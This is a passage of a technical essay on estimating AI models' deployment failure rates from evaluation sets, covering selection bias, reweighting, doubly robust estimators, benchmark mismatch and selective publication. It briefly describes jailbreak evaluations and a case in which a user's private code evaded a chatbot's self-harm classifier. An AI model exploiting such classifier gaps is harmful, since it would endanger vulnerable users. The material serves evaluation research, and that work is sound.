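For an AI model, Z could be the kind of request that a user sent to the old model. Suppose the developer recruits users based on Z, gives them the new model and lets them ask whatever they like. The new model cannot have affected requests sent before its release, so the developer can weight the users' failure rates by how often each kind of request appeared in old traffic. This works even if users adapt to the new model, because their adaptation is part of the measured outcome. Running stored prompts through the new model would miss this adaptation, since stored prompts don't change.

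The main weakness of such a trial is overlap, because people planning attacks are unlikely to join if the company is watching them, and people who start using the product only because of the new model do not appear in old traffic. I would therefore trust the trial for common failures among existing users, but not for misuse. If users send more requests when they like a model, the developer must also weight by the number of requests.

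### What later work on graphs adds

*Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) gives a condition for recovering a causal effect from the selected data alone when the analyst has measured every common cause. The effect is recoverable if and only if selection is not affected, directly or through other variables, by the outcome or by any variable that has a pathway to the outcome that bypasses the treatment.

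An evaluation set that a developer picks by content almost always violates this condition, because content affects failure. The condition also fails when users adapt, because K affects both failure and selection. Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues (2016), in *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology*, found a similar problem in studies that use data only on severe crashes to compare drivers who were at fault with drivers who were not. Alcohol can make people drive faster, and speed affects both driving faults and crash severity. The researchers concluded that these data cannot recover the effect of alcohol on the risk of being responsible for a severe accident.

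Bareinboim and Tian also gave an algorithm for graphs with unmeasured common causes, which a later paper proved complete. The algorithm can recover an effect even when checking each term of an adjustment formula separately suggests that the effect can't be recovered. Suppose a company keeps logs from only some of its offices, and software uses a difficulty score to choose which model gets each question. The score depends on the office and on the question's real difficulty, which also affects failure. Adjusting for the score removes confounding, but because the score is a collider, it also links the office, and therefore selection, to failure.

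The selected logs are still enough to estimate what the failure rate would be if the company assigned the model itself. The score would then no longer influence failure, and selection would be independent of failure. The failure rate under assignment is therefore the same in the logs as in the population, and averaging over the scores in the selected logs gives that rate. This argument holds only if the real difficulty of questions is the same across offices.

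The selection-backdoor criterion is sufficient but not necessary. In *Causal Effect Identification by Adjustment under Confounding and Selection Biases*, Correa and Bareinboim (2017) give an example where the formula is correct even though condition 2 fails. They prove that the formula is correct for every distribution compatible with the graph if and only if Z separates the outcome Y from selection given X, blocks every non-causal path between X and Y, and contains no variable on a causal path from X to Y and no descendant of such a variable. These conditions require the same measurements as the selection-backdoor criterion.

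If users change their inputs in response to the new model, those inputs lie on a causal path from the model to failure, so no argument from the causal graph can justify weighting them by old traffic. The resulting estimate could still be right by luck, for example if the changes in different kinds of input cancelled out.

*Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim) uses pairs of adjustment sets to extend these conditions to cases where external data exist for only some of the features. *Identification of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2019) gives a more powerful algorithm that is not limited to adjustment formulas. In one of its examples, the effect depends on two factors that cannot be recovered separately, but the formula needs only the sum of their product, which can be recovered from the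 external data.

None of this supplies the missing input distribution. Theorem 2 would be enough if the external data included both M and K. But the 2014 definition of recoverability with external data requires every combination of values in those data to have positive probability, and an unreleased model has probability zero in current traffic. Better algorithms cannot make up for the lack of data about how users respond to m.

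### Effects inside the selected group

Some recent results instead target the effect inside the selected group, P(y | do(x), S = 1). *s-ID* (Abouei, Mokhtarian and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of estimating the effect of smoking bans on lung cancer using data only from countries with young populations. Age influences both smoking policy and cancer. From these data, one can recover the effect of a ban in those countries but not across all countries.

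The raw score from a pre-release evaluation already measures this quantity. The theory is more useful for logs in which users chose their own model. Abouei and colleagues show that if the data come only from countries with high smoking rates, and the ban affects those rates, even the effect within that group of countries is not identifiable. A company would face the same problem if it compared two models using only conversations on sensitive topics, the choice of model affected the topic, and experienced users both preferred one model and had fewer failures.

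*Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (Abouei, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2024) allows for unmeasured common causes. It also shows how to turn the problem of recovering a population effect into one about a subgroup, so an algorithm for the subgroup problem can help with the population problem, although the two effects can still differ.

All these methods start from a known graph, which a developer may not have. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, start instead from a partial ancestral graph, which summarizes all the causal graphs that fit the pattern of independences in the data, including graphs with hidden variables and selection. Their algorithm returns a formula that is valid for every graph in the summary, and fails only if the effect is unidentifiable in at least one of them. But this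 formula, too, gives the effect conditional on selection, so it does not give the developer a way to infer the effect in deployment from the evaluation set.

### Restricting the distributions instead of the graph

Qiu and colleagues make assumptions about the shape of the distributions rather than about the graph. They also have a result for truncation, in which the data contain every case inside some region and none outside it. They assume that the logarithm of each density is a polynomial, as it is for the normal distribution, whose log density is quadratic. A polynomial's values on any small interval determine it everywhere, so in principle the visible part of the distribution determines the rest. They also assume that there is no unmeasured confounding and that every unit in the population has some chance of receiving either treatment.

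If this worked for AI inputs, a developer could test ordinary requests and extrapolate to attacks without needing overlap. I doubt that it is credible for text, which is discrete and so has no density in the required sense. A developer could use an embedding model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar texts placed close together, but nothing in how people write prompts suggests that the resulting density would have a polynomial logarithm. People send prompts for many unrelated reasons, which should produce clusters.

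A single unseen cluster can make the extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose one number summarises each input, and 99.9% of inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 0.1% are attacks, centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer tests only inputs below 3, and the model fails on every input above 5. The tested inputs would look normally distributed, since only about one in a trillion would be an attack. Extrapolating the normal curve gives 0.03 failures per 100,000 inputs, but the true rate is about 98.

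The theorem does not apply here, because a mixture of two normal distributions lies outside the family it assumes, but the developer could not tell this from the truncated data. Assumptions about a distribution's shape are more plausible for a physical measurement with a well-understood source of variation. Even there, estimation can be hard. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the bias left in their test on health records came from the complexity of the real data, including the fact that some people had only about a 5% chance of having the condition treated as the exposure.

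### Selection or transportability

So far the evaluation set has been a selected part of deployment traffic, but handwritten and synthetic prompts do not come from users. For such prompts, transportability theory gives conditions under which the results of an experiment in one setting determine a causal effect in another setting that differs in known ways.

Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2019) combine this problem with selection in *Adjustment Criteria for Generalizing Experimental Findings*. They illustrate both with trials of antidepressants in young people, in which the treated group had about twice as many suicidal thoughts and behaviours as the control group. After US regulators issued a warning, prescriptions fell, but reports suggested that suicidal events rose. Several observational studies had found a lower risk among treated patients. One possible explanation for the conflicting results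 is that trial participants differed from ordinary patients in ethnicity, race and income, which is a transportability problem. Another is that the trials excluded young people with a high initial risk of suicide, which is a selection problem.

In their graphs, a node T points to any variable whose distribution or causal mechanism may differ between the two settings. If a set of features Z separates the outcome from both T and S once the experimenter has set the treatment, and the treatment affects none of these features, the effect in the target setting is

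P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, S = 1) × P*(z),

where the asterisk marks the target setting. The paper also gives the exact condition for sets that include features affected by the treatment. Such features can matter when participants drop out. In one example, a gene therapy causes symptoms that make some patients leave the trial, so adjusting only for their background leaves selection bias. An evaluation that discards runs in which the model times out has a similar structure, because both the model and the difficulty of the task affect which runs remain.

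Selection is the right description when the test inputs come from the traffic of interest, as when staff pick prompts from logs, and the developer then mainly needs to know how they were picked. Transportability fits better when a separate process produced the inputs, or when the test and the product differ in some other way, and the developer then mainly needs to know which parts of the process differ. If only the mix of inputs differs, T points to K and the same reweighting as before applies. If the product has different tools or instructions from the test version, T points directly to Y, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct for the difference.

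After a release, traffic may shift because of the new model (an arrow from M to K) or because of something unrelated, such as a school holiday or a competitor's product (an arrow from T to K). A forecast of the failure rate needs the new input mix in either case, but only a shift that the model causes is an effect of releasing it. A company could separate the two by keeping a random group of users on the old model for a while. Changes in that group's requests would have happened without the release, and the difference between the groups would be due to the release.

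## Evaluation sets chosen by developers or taken from benchmarks

When developers choose test prompts by reading them, or take them from a benchmark, the tested model's responses don't affect which inputs are selected. The causal graph therefore has no arrow from failure (Y) to selection (S). Any link between the two must run through the inputs, so in principle a developer can correct for it by recording the right features of each input. The features must be detailed enough to remove the link, but they must also occur in both the evaluation set and deployment traffic, which becomes less likely as they get more detailed.

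### Detailed features or broad ones

Grouping inputs by their exact text gives almost perfect separation, because once the text is fixed, failure depends only on the model's random choice of words, which cannot have affected the staff's decision to include it. But this grouping gives almost no overlap, because that decision also depends on the text, so the probability that a given text enters the set is close to 0 or 1. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes the same problem in studies of how a property of a text, such as its tone, affects an outcome. The full text determines whether it has the property, so the analyst can never compare the same text with and without it. A developer would find few exact matches between test prompts and traffic, and most would be messages like "hello".

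*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that strict overlap becomes harder to satisfy as an analyst adds features. Strict overlap here would mean that the probability of selection always lies between η and 1 − η, for some margin η above 0. No classifier can then tell selected from unselected cases with accuracy above 1 − η. With 10,000 uncorrelated features, two groups of equal size and a margin of 1%, the result implies that the groups' means can differ by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation on the average feature. Features of text are correlated, which loosens this limit, but developers choose safety prompts because they differ from ordinary traffic.

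A developer can check how well an evaluation set represents deployment by training a classifier to tell test prompts from user prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier errs on only 1% of each, then 99% of user prompts fall in a region that contains 1% of the test prompts. In an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts, ten would have to represent that 99%.

Broad labels make overlap easier to achieve, but inputs with the same label may fail at different rates in evaluation and deployment. In the running example, all three kinds of input occur in the evaluation set, so overlap holds. But suppose staff choose tricky borderline prompts, and the model fails on 5% of them, compared with 1% of users' borderline prompts. Reweighting by kind then gives an estimate of 9.8 + 95 + 20 ≈ 125 failures per 100,000 inputs, when the true figure is 49.

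A finer label could fix this. Suppose the model fails on 5.5% of tricky borderline prompts and 0.5% of plain ones, and tricky prompts make up 90% of the developer's borderline prompts but 10% of users'. The overall failure rates on borderline prompts are then the same as before, 5% for the developer's and 1% for users'. A developer who can label trickiness in both samples gets the correct answer, 49. However, only 40 of the 400 borderline prompts in a 1,000-prompt set are plain, and they must represent 90% of users' borderline prompts. If staff had included no plain prompts, the set would have no overlap with users' plain prompts under the finer label, and the broad label would give 134.

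The estimate can be too low as well as too high, so developers can't assume it is cautious. It was too low in the earlier example because the developer's ordinary prompts were simpler than users' prompts. The prompts that staff consider tricky may also not be the ones the model is more likely to fail.

### Reweighting in practice

The simplest correction is stratified reweighting, the method already used on the running example. It can be very noisy even with perfect separation. With 1,000 prompts in the example's proportions, the standard error is about 70 failures per 100,000, which is larger than the failure rate being estimated. Reducing the standard error to 10 per 100,000 would take about 49,000 prompts.

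Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose a deployment-weighted score that reduces this noise. A developer grades a random part of the evaluation set carefully and collects cheap signals, such as another model's verdicts, on all of it. The score is

weighted average of the careful grades − β × (weighted average of the signals on the graded part − weighted average of the signals on the whole set),

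where the weights reflect how common each type of input is in deployment, and β measures how closely the signals track the grades. If the graded prompts happen to look worse than the full set according to the signals, the formula adjusts for that bad luck. The signals can be biased without biasing the score, since only the difference between their two averages matters. If the developer grades 10% of the set and the signals explain half the variance in the weighted grades, the variance of the score falls by 45%.

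The theorem requires known, bounded weights, and it assumes separation, meaning that the model performs equally well on benchmark and deployment inputs with the same recorded features. If separation fails, as with the tricky borderline prompts, the method estimates 125 more precisely but gets no closer to 49. Zhang and colleagues tested a related estimator, for accuracy at each difficulty level or question length, on eight benchmarks. Its mean squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than that of an estimate from careful grades alone. They did not test the deployment-weighted score.

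With density-ratio weighting, the developer doesn't have to define kinds of input by hand. The developer converts each prompt into an embedding and trains a classifier to distinguish user prompts from test prompts. If an equal mix of the two contains four times as many user prompts as test prompts near some point in the embedding space, a test prompt there gets a weight of 4.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) works through an example in which each prompt has two responses. It encodes each text as 384 numbers and reports how well the classifier separates the two samples on held-out data, how extreme the weights are before any capping, and how much the samples' average features differ. These checks can reveal poor overlap in the features that the embedding captures, but not that a feature is missing.

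When weights are extreme, analysts may want to reduce the differences between them. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a common way to do this, which is to raise every weight to a power below 1. This reduces the variance but corrects for less of the difference between the samples, which can leave a very large error when failures are rare. In the running example, taking the square root of every weight gives an estimate of about 890 failures per 100,000, 18 times the true rate, because attacks still count for 36 times their share of traffic.

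### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator combines weights with a second model, f, that predicts the probability of failure from an input's features. It needs graded results on the evaluation set and an ungraded sample of traffic. The estimate is

average of f(h) over the traffic sample + average of w(h) × [Y − f(h)] over the evaluation set,

where w(h) is the importance weight of input h. The first term predicts the failure rate in traffic. The second uses the graded prompts to correct the prediction. To keep f from being judged on data it has already fitted, analysts train f and the weights on one part of the data and compute the correction on another.

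Suppose f is right about ordinary inputs and attacks but predicts that the model fails on 3% of borderline inputs instead of 1%. The first term is then about 87 per 100,000. With correct weights, the errors on the borderline test prompts contribute a correction of −38, which brings the estimate to 49. If f is right and the weights are wrong, the estimate is still correct on average, because the prediction errors average zero for every kind of input, whatever the weights. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong even on average. In this example, doubling the borderline weight makes the correction −76 and the estimate 11.

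The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two mediocre models can together give a good estimate. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) use this property in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* to correct evaluations whose raters and conversations do not represent those in deployment. They estimate the average rating that people in the target population would give. Their prediction model uses features of the rater and the conversation, and a rating from a language model that imitates a person with the rater's characteristics.

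Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on fully synthetic data and on two data sets built from real conversations. For PRISM, they took 1,000 conversations and had GPT-5 rate helpfulness from 1 to 100 in place of human raters. The evaluation sample came from users whom the original researchers had asked to discuss controversial topics, and the target was conversations with no set topic. For DICES, they used 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. The evaluation sample contained conversations with one type of harm, and the target contained more complex conversations with several types.

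The researchers varied how much the two populations differed, how many raters dropped out, and how good the imitated ratings were, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table shows averages over these conditions. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value, so it should be about 95%.

| Method | PRISM: average error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: average error | DICES: coverage |
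| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| RePPI (uses imitated ratings, assumes random sampling) | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, directly learned weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone produced larger errors than no correction on both data sets, and about 20 times as large on PRISM. Standard weights require dividing one estimated quantity by another, so small errors in the denominator can produce very large weights. The best method learned the ratio in a single step, but its intervals still excluded the true value 14% of the time on DICES, nearly three times the intended rate.

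These results are good evidence that a developer should not rely on embedding-based weights alone. They are weaker evidence about rare failures, because the experiments estimated average ratings and the researchers created the sampling bias themselves. In the running example, a 1,000-prompt evaluation would most likely contain no failures on ordinary inputs, so a prediction model could learn almost nothing about the failure rate on those inputs.

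Double robustness does not help when selection and failure are still related after accounting for the features. With the tricky borderline prompts, f would learn a 5% failure rate, the weights for the three kinds would be correct, and the estimate would be 125. Guerdan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ratings follow the same distribution in both populations, given the recorded features.

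*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows that estimates of a model's performance can be biased when an embedding omits something important. Lin and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict GPT-4.1's performance on two altered versions of the set. One version changed surface details such as numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed. The doubly robust estimate overestimated performance on both, by more when the reasoning changed. Memorised answers may explain part of the error, since Lin and colleagues expected that GPT-4.1 had seen MATH in training.

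Another measure of overlap is the average squared weight, which equals 1 only if every weight is 1. For the problems with changed reasoning, it was close to 1 with older text encoders such as BERT, which detected almost no difference between the two sets, so weighting would have made almost no correction. It was much higher with GPT-4.1, which could detect the difference. A developer who sees good overlap should therefore check whether the encoder can recognise what makes a prompt hard.

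### How far benchmarks are from traffic

Most benchmarks were not designed to represent any product's traffic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity in wording was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Similarity measured with embeddings was 0.19 and 0.055, respectively. On measures of the distance between whole distributions, however, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020).

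Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use. A set of attack prompts could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing whether it resembles real attacks would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one. The similarity figures would be much the same whether AdvBench sampled attacks well or poorly, but they do show that neither benchmark represents traffic as a whole.

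A perfect score on such a benchmark bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in it. If a model fails on none of AdvBench's 520 prompts, and these are independent draws, its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. As Kaur points out, this result doesn't bound the failure rate in deployment without an assumption linking the two rates. In the running example, a model that never failed on attacks would still fail on 29 of every 100,000 inputs, all of them ordinary or borderline, which is 59% of the original number of failures.

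A benchmark can also cover the right subject but lack the kinds of requests users make. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, whereas users want broader practical knowledge and structured explanations. Reweighting the questions by topic would not add the missing practical requests.

The mix of questions affects scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, divided 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into groups of questions that models handle similarly, then removed questions from overrepresented groups. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed fairly stable, but scores on the medical benchmark PubMedQA changed substantially. A developer could use this rebalancing as a quick check. If the score barely changes, the proportions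 of these groups matter little, although groups missing from the benchmark could still matter.

### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

A benchmark can match deployment traffic by topic and still be much harder or easier. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) places every question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and treats a benchmark as a distribution along that scale. It measures the mismatch with a target distribution by the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance that questions would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

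Their theorem concerns the gap in performance between two models. If the gap changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap under the target distribution by at most L × W. When the target gap is larger than L × W, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly. The same argument applies to a single model's failure rate, with L as the steepest slope of its failure curve.

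Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers question difficulty and test-taker ability together. For most benchmarks they ran 12 models with up to 32 attempts per question, and for tests of AI agents they used published results. The mismatch ranged from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard to 0.178 for ScienceQA, and was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks.

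These distances are from a uniform distribution, not from the distribution of user inputs. Sun and colleagues defend the uniform distribution as a neutral default when nobody knows the right target. To find the difficulty of user inputs on this scale, a developer would have to grade several models' answers to a sample of traffic, and those grades would already give a direct estimate of the models' failure rates.

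The bound is also too loose for rare failures. A failure curve that rises steadily from 0% on the easiest inputs to 100% on the hardest has a slope of 1, so a mismatch of 0.10 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, about 200 times the failure rate in the running example. The bound is more useful for comparing two models whose scores are far apart.

A benchmark may also have no questions in some range of difficulty. A change in performance confined to that range can leave the score unchanged, however many times the developer repeats the test. Sun and colleagues found a gap covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale in 8 of the 25 benchmarks. They fill the gaps by using a language model to rewrite existing questions, which improves coverage but does not make the mix of questions more like deployment traffic.

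A benchmark with poor coverage can also make a model look too reliable. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents tasks as points on a line and assumes that a model is accurate near tasks it knows and less accurate in the gaps between them. Suppose gaps of length 2 and 8 alternate. The average gap is 5, but 80% of evenly spread tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average task falls in a gap of length 6.8. An evaluator who samples each gap equally would therefore underestimate users' risk of errors. But real users may ask mostly about subjects that are common in the training data, in which case they would meet fewer errors than Gans's model predicts.

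### Prompts that no user sends

Some handwritten prompts never occur in deployment. An exact importance weight for such a prompt would be zero, so it would drop out of the estimate and the effort of running it would be wasted. Developers keep these prompts anyway because they expect them to represent real prompts of the same kind. This requires the transportability assumption that handwritten and real prompts have the same failure rate, given the recorded features.

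Benchmark prompts may not resemble what users write in deployment. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes prompts in prominent benchmarks as highly formal, like standardised tests or technical documents, while real users write in a conversational, unstructured and often ambiguous way. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to judge whether prompts resembled deployment. The probe classified 14.8% of the original test prompts as deployment-like. Targeted rewriting raised the share to 26.4%, whereas random changes raised it only to 15.1%. These percentages depend on the probe's cutoff, but the comparison suggests that rewriting makes prompts more like deployment and that most still look like tests afterwards.

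Real conversations can contain things a prompt writer would be unlikely to invent. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developer employs several of them. One user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the product's safety classifier did not trigger. An evaluation set without such exchanges does not cover this part of traffic, and a broad label such as "self-harm" would hide the gap.

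The same study shows how different the proportions can be. On a published set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash produced potentially harmful content 6.2% of the time. Clinicians who reviewed 600 random user conversations found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Multiplying 6.2% by the 1% of conversations that involved risk would not give a deployment failure rate, because the benchmark counted harmful content from the model alone, whereas the review counted missing crisis resources in the full product.

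### Choosing which results to publish

A developer that runs many evaluations and publishes only some of them adds a second selection step. This step can depend on the results, even if staff chose every prompt before seeing any responses. If it does, an outsider who has only the published figures is in the case of Theorem 1 where the outcome affects selection, and cannot determine the failure rate by reweighting those figures.

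Chance alone can make the bias large. Suppose a developer runs 20 evaluations with 500 prompts each, and the model's true failure rate is 1% on all of them. The five lowest scores would average about 0.5%. With 5,000 prompts per evaluation, they would average about 0.83%. Larger tests therefore reduce this effect, but they do not help if the developer leaves out evaluations on which the model has a higher true failure rate.

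The evidence on selective publication consists mostly of incentives and examples, not measurements of how often it happens. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) counted 57 uses of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench but only three of SWE-Lancer. Developers may have withheld bad SWE-Lancer scores, or they may never have run the test. Collecting published results in one place does not solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on a community repository, warns that the results missing from the repository probably differ systematically from those in it.

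Developers can also choose which version of a system to report on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, criticises reports that give results only for models with safeguards applied, because the models may be more dangerous if someone bypasses the safeguards. For estimating the deployment failure rate, the version with safeguards is the right one to test, provided users receive the same safeguards and the test includes realistic attempts to bypass them. Results without safeguards are useful for judging what would happen if those attempts succeeded.

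Even published results can lack the numbers a reader needs. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm measure with both an exact count of failures and an exact total. That measure, in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, was harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The deployment failure rate is an average over responses, so a count of harmful responses would be more useful than a count of prompts.

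Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy. If a developer also committed to publishing every registered result, it could no longer choose which figures to show outsiders based on the outcomes. Outsiders could then apply the same corrections as the developer, provided they also had the features of the test prompts and the mix of inputs in traffic.

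## Evaluation sets filtered by failures

Some inputs enter an evaluation set because a model failed on them, not because a developer read and chose them. What a developer can learn about the deployment failure rate from such a set depends on which model failed and whether the developer then trained the new model on those failures. The sources below do not calculate deployment rates from these sets, so the graphs and rate calculations here are derived from the 2014 theorems.

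### Inputs that the tested model failed on

Suppose staff try out a new model before release and report the bad answers they notice. The kind of input (K) affects failure (Y), and failure affects selection (S), so the graph is K → Y → S. No recorded feature can separate failure from selection, because an arrow joins them directly. By Theorem 1, the evaluation set alone does not determine the failure rate, as Worlds A and B illustrate.

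A developer could estimate the failure rate from a filtered set if it knew how the filter worked. Suppose staff send a model 100,000 inputs and report 40 failures. The failure rate on those inputs is 80 per 100,000 if staff report half of all failures, but 800 per 100,000 if they report one in twenty. The developer would therefore have to log the total number of inputs and estimate the share of failures that staff report, for example by grading a random sample of the unreported responses.

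### Inputs that an earlier model failed on

Developers can also test a new model on the recorded failures of an old one, as OpenAI does with its Production Benchmarks. The new model's responses then don't affect which inputs are selected, but the two models' failures are still linked because an input that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. In the graph, the path is S ← old model fails ← input → new model fails.

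Fixing the old model's outcome blocks this path, so that outcome is a separating feature in the sense of Theorem 2. If the traffic stays the same, the new model's failure rate is

R(new) = P(new fails | old failed) × P(old failed) + P(new fails | old succeeded) × P(old succeeded).

The developer may know from monitoring how often the old model failed, and the evaluation set gives P(new fails | old failed). But the set has no overlap with the inputs on which the old model succeeded, which are nearly all of traffic, so it provides no data on P(new fails | old succeeded).

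Suppose the old model failed on 50 of every 100,000 inputs, and the new model still fails on 30% of those 50. The table shows two possible failure rates for the new model on the other 99,950.

| Failures per 100,000 inputs | New model fails on 0.01% of the rest | New model fails on 0.1% of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the old model failed | 15 | 15 |
| Where the old model succeeded | 10 | 100 |
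| Total | 25 | 115 |

The new model scores 30% on the evaluation set in both cases, but its deployment failure rate is half the old model's in one and more than double in the other. The new model is safer than the old model only if it fails on less than 0.035% of the inputs that the old model handled correctly.

The developer could estimate the rate by also testing the new model on a random sample of those inputs. If the new model failed on 10 out of 10,000, the developer would estimate the missing term at about 100 per 100,000. To be 95% confident that the new model is at least as safe as the old one, the developer would need about 8,600 such inputs without a single failure, assuming the 30% is exact. A random sample of 8,600 inputs from all traffic would be almost the same, since it would contain only about four old failures. The failure-filtered set therefore does very little to reduce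 the number of inputs needed to estimate the rate.

The calculation also assumes that the recorded failures are typical of the old model's failures. A set built from errors that users flagged, like one of OpenAI's factuality tests, contains only errors that users noticed. If new models fix obvious errors more often than subtle ones, the share of failures that persist will be higher in traffic than in the set.

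### Regression to the mean

Because a model's responses vary from run to run, some recorded failures happen by chance on inputs it usually handles well. If the developer reruns the unchanged model on all the inputs it failed, it will fail less often. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If p is the model's probability of failing on an input, the share of recorded failures on which it fails again is

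average of p² ÷ average of p,

where both averages are over deployment traffic. If every input had the same p of 0.05%, the model would fail again on only 0.05% of its recorded failures. If it always failed on one input in 2,000 and never on the others, it would fail again on all of them. The deployment failure rate is 50 per 100,000 in both cases.

In the running example, if all inputs of one kind have the same p, the model fails again on 8.6% of its recorded failures. A developer who compared this with the original 100% would conclude that 91% of the failures had been fixed, even though the model had not changed. The deployment failure rate would still be 49 per 100,000, and most of the failures would now be on other inputs.

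Rerunning the old model alongside the new one removes this illusion, but the comparison still favours the new model because it uses the inputs the old model was most likely to fail on. In the running example, the second model fails more often in deployment than the first, but it would fail on only 4.3% of the first model's recorded failures, while the first model would fail again on 8.6%.

Regression to the mean also affects benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that contributors first tried on several leading models. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and these went on to human reviewers. GPT-4o and o1, which both predate the benchmark's release, still scored 2.7% and 8.0% on the final questions. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the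 models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The same randomness complicates regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests to check that an update has not broken anything. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which tests to rerun, builds on an argument that one new failure does not show that a system has got worse, and that testers should instead look for changes across groups of related inputs on which the model performs similarly.

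### Failures used for training

Developers often train the next model on the failures they have found. Including an input in the set then changes how the new model responds to it, which adds an arrow to the graph from selection, S, to the new model's outcome. Conditioning on recorded features cannot block a direct arrow, so if developers test the new model on the same inputs, its score no longer estimates even P(new fails | old failed).

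Suppose the old model fails on 50 of every 100,000 inputs, and the developer has recorded one in 50 of those failing inputs. Training fixes 95% of the recorded failures but only 20% of the others. The new model then fails on 5% of the recorded inputs. Applying that rate to all 50 original failures gives an estimate of 2.5 remaining per 100,000 inputs, when about 39 actually remain.

Holding out a random half of the recorded failures from training would solve this part of the problem, since the new model would fail on about 80% of the held-out half. OpenAI used a stricter test for GPT-6 Astra. In its fixed jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, it generated half the prompts with an attacker model that had not produced any of the training data. This also tests whether the training works against another attacker's methods. Neither holdout provides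 data on the inputs that the old model handled correctly, where the training may have caused new failures.

### Comparing models on adversarially filtered sets

Filtering by one model's failures can also distort comparisons between other models. The most systematic evidence concerns models much smaller than today's, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding data sets with each of 18 models in turn. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal representations of the examples, then removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right.

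On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change a model's rank. The ranking also depended on which model was used as the filter. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, all but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose.

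Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a data set of examples that people wrote to fool particular models. In the second and third rounds, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large. A new copy of RoBERTa-Large, trained on other data, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most models scored around chance. The researchers recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how hard the set is.

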